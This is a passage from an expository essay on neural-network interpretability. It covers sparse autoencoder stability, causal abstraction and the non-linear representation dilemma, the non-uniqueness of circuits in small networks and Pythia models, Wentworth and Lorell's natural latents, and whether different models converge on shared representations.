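| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the separation penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With the refining encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, the full redesign worked almost perfectly. On a real language model, it had the lowest reconstruction error, but its components were slightly less consistent across training runs than those of the standard design. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which may settle on different solutions from different starting points. Another possible explanation is that the language model's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sparse sums of fixed directions. The results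 don't show which explanation is right.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the elements of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for briefly training new SAEs. The new SAEs were much more stable and captured nearly as much of the variation as the originals. Others have tied the directions to examples in the data, combined several SAEs, or imposed an order on the elements. These methods make SAEs more consistent, which is useful, but choosing elements because they recur will raise stability whether or not they are the network's own components.

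Another option is to collect different data. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. It doesn't require a list of concepts in advance, but the concepts must vary separately. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method can't separate the two, no matter how many pairs it trains on.

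## Whether experiments on the network determine a unique explanation

Several lists of components can fit the same recorded activations, but researchers can also overwrite activations and see how the output changes. Two explanations that fit the recordings may predict different changes, so researchers could in principle use interventions to choose between them. Whether this works depends on the standard an explanation must meet. The theory of causal abstraction provides a precise one by defining when a network implements an algorithm.

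### Swapping values between runs

One simple task has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 0 or 1. The answer is yes if the pairs $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ both match or if neither does, and no otherwise. So the answer is yes for (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and for (1, 0, 0, 1), where neither does, but no for (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second does. An obvious algorithm sets $S_1$ to 1 if $a = b$ and to 0 otherwise, sets $S_2$ the same way for $c$ and $d$, and answers yes if $S_1 = S_2$.

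Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for this task. In a simplified version, the first layer has four neurons,

$$h_1 = [a-b]_+,\quad h_2 = [b-a]_+,\quad h_3 = [c-d]_+,\quad h_4 = [d-c]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative number with 0. Later neurons compute

$$y = \left|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)\right|,$$

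and the network answers yes if $y$ is below 0.5. To claim that this network implements the algorithm, we have to say where the algorithm's variables are. Let $S_1$ be 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ is below 0.5, and let $S_2$ be 1 when $h_3 + h_4$ is below 0.5.

An interchange intervention tests the claim by copying a value from one run into another. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) gives the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), so $y = 1$ and the network outputs no. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the activations (0, 0, 1, 0). Copying $S_1$ from the second run into the first changes $S_1$ from 0 to 1. Since $S_2$ is already 1 in the first run, the algorithm now outputs yes. The corresponding intervention on the network copies $h_1$ and $h_2$. The activations become (0, 0, 0, 0), so $y$ falls to 0 and the network also outputs yes.

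Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such experiments in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With 16 inputs to copy from and 16 to copy into, there are 256 experiments on $S_1$. All of them succeed, so the IIA is 100%. Causal abstraction requires agreement for every intervention $i$ in a stated set:

$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i).$$

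Here $\omega$ maps an intervention on the network to one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables.

The test can rule out an algorithm even if it gives the right answer on every input. Suppose somebody proposes that the network compares across the pairs, setting $T_1$ to 1 if $a = c$ and $T_2$ to 1 if $b = d$, and answering yes if $T_1 = T_2$. This cross-pairing algorithm gets all 16 inputs right. But (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same activations in the network, while $T_1$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If the network used this algorithm, copying $T_1$ from these two inputs into the same run would give two different answers. The copied activations are identical, so the answers must be the same, and the algorithm fails the test wherever in the network we look for its variables.

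In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely match separate groups of neurons. Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on a version of the task and found no groups of neurons that matched $S_1$ and $S_2$, but found a match after rotating the axes of the activations. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that translates a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. They overwrite some of those coordinates and use $\phi^{-1}$ to translate the result back into activations. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, they propose an algorithm, assign coordinates to its variables, and train $\phi$ to make the network's answers after interventions match the algorithm's. They then measure IIA on interventions not used in training.

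The original method allows only rotations and reflections, which amounts to assuming the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that restriction. Since some representations seem to be non-linear, a natural question is what happens without the restriction.

### A theorem that lets every algorithm fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted alignment map makes the test trivial. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

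1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so no two inputs give the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes it the clear winner.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with at least one neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
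5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Then some alignment map gives the algorithm an IIA of 100% on that network, for all interventions that copy values from other runs.

A small change to the toy network shows how the proof works. The cross-pairing algorithm did not fit the original network because the network's first layer discards information about the input. We can add two neurons, $h_5 = b$ and $h_6 = d$, which the later layers ignore. The network's outputs stay the same, but its 16 inputs now produce 16 different sets of activations.

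We number the inputs from 0 to 15 and let $\phi$ write an input's number into all six new coordinates, so that input 9 becomes (9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9). Any one coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can read $T_1$ from the first coordinate by looking up whether $a = c$. Copying $T_1$ from input 5 into the run on input 9 gives (5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9), a mixture that no input produces. The inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ has to turn this mixture into activations, but nothing restricts which ones. We let it return $(0, 0, 0, 0, t, 0)$ if the algorithm's answer is yes and $(1, 0, 0, 0, t, 0)$ if it is no. There are 240 mixtures, and giving each its own value of $t$ from 2 to 241 keeps the map invertible.

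The cross-pairing algorithm now passes every interchange test on $T_1$, but the network's answer still doesn't depend on a comparison of $a$ with $c$. That comparison happens in the alignment map, which looks up the required answer and gives the later layers activations that produce it.

The general proof follows the same plan. If the set of inputs is countable, so is the set of mixtures that arise from copying values between runs. But the set of activations that produce a given answer is uncountable, because when one output clearly scores highest, a small change to the activations leaves it highest. So every mixture can be given an unused state with the right answer. The spare neuron carries information about earlier variables forward, and the argument repeats layer by layer.

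The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer, the usual design for a language model, almost certainly keeps its inputs distinct. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they tested. The third assumption would fail if a language model could not produce some words from its last layer, but this seems to be rare. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them, which is a more basic gap.

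### Perfect scores from networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. The simplest used single neurons, the next were linear, and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

The first experiment used a harder version of the matching task, in which each of the four inputs was a list of four numbers, and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. For the algorithm that checks both pairs separately, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first. Someone who trusted linear maps would have concluded that the network holds the two comparisons in its early layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The task had only two possible answers, and the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even on networks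 whose weights were still random.

The researchers then tested language models on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person who gives the object is the first or the second one named. The researchers tried to align this algorithm with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size.

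These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. They are possible because the map is trained with the right answers. A random network preserves enough information about the text for the map to work out the answer, and the map can then learn which activations make the network produce the right name. So a high IIA depends on both the network and the map, and alone it doesn't show how much each contributed.

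Linear maps seem to contribute less than complex ones. In the model with 410 million parameters, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while a complex map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't justify the inclination formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. Probes raised the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn a property itself, and researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

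Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it relies on perfect knowledge of the network and of every state the network can reach. The maps they trained did work on new examples, which the theorem does not guarantee. But IIA was low when the training and test texts used different names. A map that had captured the variable "the first person named is the giver" should work for any names, so the low IIA suggests that the trained maps had learned something about particular names instead.

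### An older argument about rocks and programs

Philosophers faced a similar problem in defining when a physical object implements a program. On a simple account, it does so if we can map its states to the program's states so that they occur in the program's order. A cup of coffee that cools from 80 to 70, 60 and 50 degrees would then implement a traffic light, if we map the four temperatures to red, green, amber and red. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind to show that the simple account is trivial, since almost any object would implement almost any computation.

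David Chalmers replied in 1996 with stricter conditions, which the coffee does not meet. A program's state usually has several components, and each must correspond to a separate part of the object. The causal relations between those parts must also match the program's, including in situations that never arise. If the traffic light has a button for pedestrians, some part of the coffee must correspond to the button, and changing that part must change the sequence in the right way.

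Causal abstraction is a precise version of Chalmers's conditions, so Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. It is stronger because the alignment satisfies causal conditions that Putnam's mappings ignored, but its scope is much narrower. The theorem applies only to networks that already solve the task and keep their inputs distinct, and only to algorithms that give the same answers. It doesn't imply that a cup of coffee implements a traffic light's algorithm, or that a network that recognises cats implements a chess program.

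### Which maps should count

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still define implementation in terms of causal abstraction. Anyone who could construct the strange map for the cross-pairing algorithm would have complete control over the network's answers in terms of $T_1$. On the view that causal explanation is about control and about what would happen if things were different, this is a real causal fact about the network. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

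People usually want an explanation of a system to predict what it will do with new inputs, or after further training, as well as account for the behaviour they have already tested. Suppose a child can do the matching task with shapes and faces. If we explain this by saying the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we expect the child to manage a new version with arrows. The explanation is good to the extent that such predictions come true. Geiger and colleagues argue that they will come true only if the map finds the variables in a form that is "native" to how the system works, so that new inputs reach the same variables in the same way. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear maps to help predict a language model's answers on unfamiliar variants of a task.

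This is a good reply because it turns a dispute about definitions into something people can test. The complex maps failed such a test on new names, which counts against them however high their original scores were. Geiger and colleagues also remark that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the maps with reversible networks, but this is true of only one algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step. The maps for the other algorithms were learnable, so the method can't rely on such maps being too hard to learn in practice.

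The reply does not specify which maps are native. Allowing only linear maps excludes the lookup table in the toy example, but it also excludes real variables such as the second letter in an onion representation, which no direction can separate. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and the task. Until someone can derive that restriction, a researcher who reports an alignment should also report how well the same kind of map performs on an untrained network and on inputs that differ from the map's training data.

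### Counting every explanation of a small network

Restricting the maps doesn't make explanations unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one against fixed criteria. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

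One way to look for an explanation is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the circuits that still answered perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cutoff between activations that mean 0 and activations that mean 1. A reading passed if the values of earlier gates always determined the value of the next one.

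Under this requirement, the toy circuit from the first section has only one interpretation. Neuron A computes $x + y$, so its activations for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. We could read it as OR by putting the cutoff between 0 and 1, or as AND by putting it between 1 and 2. Neuron B is active only when both inputs are on, so it has to be AND. If A were AND too, both gates would be 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), although the circuit's output differs between them. A therefore has to be OR.

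The trained network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. The other way to look for an explanation is to start with an algorithm and search for its variables in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map their variables onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

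Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer neurons unused. Networks trained on more tasks may therefore be less ambiguous, but a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

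Redundancy accounts for some of this. Suppose we add an exact copy of neuron B, called B′, to the toy circuit. The output becomes $A - 2B - 2B'$, which is read as yes if it is above 0.5. When both inputs are on, the copy changes the output from 0 to −2, but the answer is still no. Removing either B or B′ changes no answers, so there are three perfect circuits: A with B, A with B′, and all three neurons. Each neuron does the same thing in every circuit that includes it. The many interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, since they assign different gates to the same neurons.

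### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can check whether the circuits they find differ. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and should produce "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data.

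They searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes the connections between a model's parts that make little difference to the output. They ran it three times for each model in each of five conditions, which produced 75 circuits. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands, and the fifth used a natural mixture. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger. From these results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

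The circuits were interchangeable. Connections found only for one frequency band also helped with the other bands. The connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Copying internal activations between runs with rare and common words also gave no sign of different computations. Repeated searches within one band found different circuits that worked equally well. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

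Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models on an artificial task in which one cue means "copy from the text" and another means "answer from memory". Direct experiments showed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The result for copying is still limited because the researchers didn't look for differences between word positions or between features inside a single part of the model.

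Their study also shows that a common test can make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every connection out of its chosen parts, including those the search had removed. Keeping only the connections in the circuit lowered its accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. When a circuit passes the looser test, much of its accuracy may therefore come from connections that aren't part of the explanation.

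Redundancy explains why the same search method can return different circuits for the same network. In the toy circuit with two copies of B, a method that removes connections one at a time will drop whichever copy it tests first and must then keep the other. If a small change in the data alters the order, the method returns a different circuit.

### All the subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026, preprint) tested a kind of demonstration that appeared in Cammarata's essay on clean neurons. Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle that requires working out who killed the main character's father in *The Lion King*. When researchers removed a group of 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", the main character. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, it still answered "Scar" with 91% confidence.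 This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

Yavuz used smaller models and 20 two-step questions of this type. For each question that a model could answer, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those they have when the model answers only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" With 12 neurons, he could test all 4,096 subsets. An answer counts as flipped if the model then scores the first-step answer, "Simba" in this example, higher than the correct one.

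| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

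The result in the last row depends on how close the model was to changing its answer, so it is weaker evidence against a unique set of responsible neurons than it looks. Suppose each of the 12 neurons moves the model one step towards "Simba". If the model needs four steps, any four neurons are enough, and the 12 contain three separate groups of four. If it needs eight, a subset must have at least eight neurons, and any two such subsets overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. The data fit this account fairly well. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model preferred the right answer only slightly, compared with 4 of the 13 where it preferred it strongly. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so this pattern still needs to be tested on new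 data.

Another experiment in the preprint casts more doubt on this style of evidence. Yavuz set 12 neurons of a smaller Qwen model to zero while it answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when he replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. Someone relying on the usual comparison with random neurons could easily have called them a "capital cities" group.

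This small study covers at most 11 questions per model and only models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and its conclusions about uniqueness apply only within the 12 neurons selected each time. Yavuz also judged the separate subsets by which answer the model preferred and didn't check what text it would then write. But larger studies have found similar results. Yavuz cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single connection was indispensable.

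### Why a longer search may not help

Finding the smallest circuit might settle the matter, but there is a computational obstacle. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, whereas the graph of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that Makou and colleagues searched has 80,581 connections, and the number of subsets of those has more than 24,000 digits. A large number of candidates doesn't always make a search infeasible, since computers find the shortest route between two cities without trying every route. However, Méloux and colleagues call listing all the circuits of a complex model intractable and suggest that interpretability may have fundamental limits. They base this on two 2024 papers by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, which study how hard such questions about networks are.

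Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, such as removing one connection at a time, and generally can't rule out a smaller circuit. This limits only what people can find out, so it isn't evidence against the existence of circuits. The smallest circuit also isn't necessarily the right one. A and B form a smaller circuit than A, B and B′, but the network uses all three neurons. As Méloux and colleagues point out, it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

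### Do rival explanations count against existence?

Philosophers of science who defend explanatory pluralism think a complex system can have several good explanations. Often the explanations answer different questions or leave out different details. For example, a biologist might explain a heartbeat by its function, and a chemist by the movement of ions. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation. They suggest that one could still accept many explanations on practical grounds, if all of them allow people to predict and control the network well. They also mention physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but give identical predictions.

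Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite view, that a single underlying explanation is implicit in the network and researchers try to extract it. Their standard of explanatory faithfulness, which compares the activations an explanation gives at each layer with the network's own, does rule out some explanations. In the circuit with two copies of B, a smaller circuit with only A and one B gives every answer correctly, but when both inputs are on, it outputs 0 and the network outputs −2, so it is accurate but not perfectly faithful. The same standard would probably reject many of the 85 perfect XOR circuits, because Méloux and colleagues tested only whether the circuits gave the right answers.

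A network can have more than one faithful explanation. Two interpretations can match all of its activations and still assign different logic gates to them. The most faithful explanation would be a complete copy of the network, but that would explain nothing. People therefore have to give up some faithfulness for brevity, and they can do this in more than one way. The case for one underlying explanation is convincing as a claim that there is one set of facts about what the network does, but less so as a claim that only one short description is true to those facts.

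Whether rival explanations threaten the existence requirement depends on what they disagree about. "B cancels the output when both inputs are on" and "B′ cancels the output when both inputs are on" are both true, and both neurons exist, but it would be wrong to call either one the only part that does this. Papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task often make this stronger claim of uniqueness, and the results from Pythia are good evidence against it.

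The two algorithms for the matching task conflict, since only one of them implies that the network's answer depends on comparing $a$ with $c$. Interchange interventions can't distinguish them once the map is unrestricted, but other experiments can. Suppose we run the six-neuron network on (1, 0, 1, 1) and change $h_1$ from 1 to 0.2, a state that no input or swap produces. The original algorithm correctly predicts that the answer will change to yes, because $h_1 + h_2$ is now below 0.5. The cross-pairing algorithm makes no prediction, because its lookup table has no entry for that state. The clock-hand description of the circle network had the same advantage over the table of sums.

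When no experiment distinguishes between competing explanations, researchers can still look for components the explanations share. In Yavuz's study, four different sets of four neurons made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba", and all four included the same two neurons. Makou and colleagues found that circuits that otherwise looked different shared a core that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Appearing in every adequate explanation is much stronger evidence that a component is really in the network than appearing in just one, even one that scores 100%.

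## Theories of why networks would learn components that people share

If the same neurons appear in every adequate explanation of a network, the network probably relies on them. But this doesn't explain why a network would have such parts or why people could understand them. Some theories try to answer both questions by deriving components from the world that networks and people both have to predict. Others derive them from the training process.

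### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that the world has relatively short summaries that capture what matters for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on them. For example, a litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, too many for anyone to track, but a single number, its temperature, predicts a lot about how the air will behave. If networks learned summaries like this one and people already had them, the existence and conveyance requirements would both be much easier to meet.

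Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing the variable directly. Suppose the observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation*: for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
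2. *Redundancy*: either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Mediation requires the latent to include everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy prevents it from including anything else. For two well-separated pockets of air, temperature nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer in either pocket gives nearly the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature can't use the positions of the molecules in one pocket to predict those in the other.

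### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose we flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, the probability that it lands heads. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the last 500. If the first half has 305 heads and the second has 294, the two estimates of the bias are 0.61 and 0.588. With a true bias of 0.6, an estimate from 500 flips is typically off by about 0.02, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one half from seeing the other.

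Other summaries of the flips meet only one condition. The complete record of the first half mediates, but we couldn't reconstruct it from the second half. The more common side is nearly always the same in both halves, unless the coin is close to fair, but it doesn't mediate. If we know only that heads is more common, the bias could be 0.55 or 0.95, so the first half would still help us predict the second.

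The choice of parts also matters. If each part were a single flip, redundancy would fail badly, because one can learn little about a coin's bias from one flip. Someone who began by treating every bias as equally likely would move their estimate only from 0.5 to 0.67 after seeing one head.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts, and either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda'$, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. The exact case has a short proof. Given $\Lambda$, the parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

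When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem becomes

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The left side is an entropy that measures, in bits, how uncertain someone who knows $\Lambda$ remains about $\Lambda'$. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The two terms on the right measure how far mediation and redundancy fail.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate these errors for two batches of 1,000 flips, with every bias equally likely beforehand. $\Lambda$ is the bias and $\Lambda'$ is the more common side in the first batch. Seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. This is plausible because the batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time and leaves roughly 1 bit of uncertainty. Mediation holds exactly, so the theorem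 guarantees that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

### When one system can translate another's concepts

The theorem also applies to two agents with different internal concepts, whom Wentworth and Lorell call Alice and Bob. They make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, the guarantee follows from the theorem above. The guarantee also requires hers to be natural, because Bob's latent could be the whole of $X_1$ or the whole of $X_2$, so Alice must be able to work hers out from either.

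If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. For example, Alice and Bob might both have the concept of the coin's bias, but Alice stores it as the probability of heads, 0.6, and Bob stores it as the odds, 1.5 to 1.

The theorem's guarantee is precise but weak, because it covers a Bob who has only stored the raw data. It would even cover a Bob who encrypted the first 500 flips with a fixed key and stored the result, since some function still maps his record to the bias. The theorem therefore can't show that a network has a component for the bias, or that anyone could find the translation in practice. The unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

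Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason why a network would store a summary instead of raw data. Any latent that mediates between two parts of the data must contain at least the information in the natural latent, so a system that must predict one part from the other through a narrow channel should tend to keep only that information. For example, recording 500 coin flips takes 500 bits, but recording the number of heads takes fewer than 9. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a theorem about trained networks, and it is unclear whether a language model's layers, with thousands of activations each, are narrow enough for it to apply.

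Some data have no natural latent. Suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1 equally often and agree 80% of the time. All four combinations occur, so only a constant can be worked out exactly from either sensor alone, and a constant doesn't explain why they tend to agree. The first sensor's reading mediates, since the two sensors are independent once we know it, but knowing the second sensor's reading still leaves 0.72 of the first's 1 bit uncertain. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines on its own. How often real data approximately meet this condition is an empirical question.

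### Objections to the theory

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work, which described abstractions as information repeated in many parts of a system. They separated the claim that many minds and machines learn similar abstractions from the claim that this redundancy is the right mathematical description of abstractions. They thought the second claim needed much more work and that several important steps lacked theoretical support.

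One complaint was that the theorems described infinite limits, whereas real abstractions occur in finite systems. Wentworth agreed. *Natural Latents* largely resolves this problem because its error bounds apply to any finite system.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two thermometers always agree, each reading 1 for hot or 0 for cold. The temperature is a natural latent, because either reading reveals it. But we could describe the same data with the first reading and the difference between the two. The difference is always 0, so it reveals nothing about the temperature, and the temperature is therefore no longer a natural latent. The critics pointed out that physicists often choose variables of this kind, such as the centre of mass of a group of particles and each particle's distance from it.

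Wentworth replied that physical space provides a preferred division, because it makes little sense to mix the states of distant places. The critics were unconvinced, and the later theorem assumes that the agents agree on how to divide their observations. This assumption is reasonable for pockets of gas but less obviously so for text. Numbers are also difficult, because whether each part contains information about the number of objects depends on the division. If the parts are three objects on a floor, no single object reveals that there are three, but if the parts are two photographs of the floor, each photograph does.

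Chan, Lang and Jenner's other two complaints mostly still stand. They wanted an account of how a system encodes its abstractions, and more experiments. Wentworth accepted that the results didn't cover encoding. A theory of components needs to explain encoding, since a latent that is some function of a million activations could be anywhere in the network. Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, but *Natural Latents* contains no experiment on a neural network.

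It may be too early to expect more from these theories. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* argues that the early stages of a rigorous theory often look nothing like the subject it is meant to explain. Its example is algebraic topology, where the study of shapes begins with tedious details about the edges of triangles. The field is also small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that it has the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers, and lists newer theories, including Sam Eisenstat's "condensation".

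### Do different models agree with each other?

A more direct approach is to train different networks and compare them. The universality hypothesis is that they learn the same features and circuits. The evidence about individual components is mixed. Dravid and colleagues found in 2023 that vision models with different designs and training data share some neurons that respond to similar visual concepts. In the same year, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on a family of mathematical tasks that includes addition modulo $p$. The networks learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same order.

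Most recent work compares whole representations rather than individual components. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they are trained with different objectives, datasets and kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main evidence came from comparing vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions.

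They measured agreement by nearest neighbours. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{c_i}{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures, $k$ is the length of each list and $c_i$ is the number of items on both lists for picture $i$. For example, if $k = 3$ and the neighbours of a car are a bus, a truck and a red door in one model and a bus, a truck and a garage in the other, that item scores 2/3. More capable language models agreed better with vision models.

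Two models could match fully on this score and still have different components. Rotating a layer's activations by 45 degrees changes what every neuron responds to but keeps the distances between activations the same, so each input has the same neighbours in the original and the rotated copy. The ambiguity in the Gaussian example would therefore remain even if models converged completely. Agreement could show that models place the same inputs near each other, which would be a good start for a theory of shared components.

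### How much agreement survives closer tests

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger models can seem more similar than they are. Wider layers raise some similarity scores even when the activations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

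To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, for instance, falls to 0.125.

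The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data. The correlation between a language model's capability and its score on linear CKA, a popular measure of this type, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

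*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that "local" is the wrong description of what survives. The researchers connected all 1,024 items in each model with the shortest possible set of 1,023 links, then counted how many links two models shared. This compares structure across the whole collection without comparing distances. Agreement on links again rose with capability, and its correlation with agreement on neighbours was 0.968 across 204 pairs of models.

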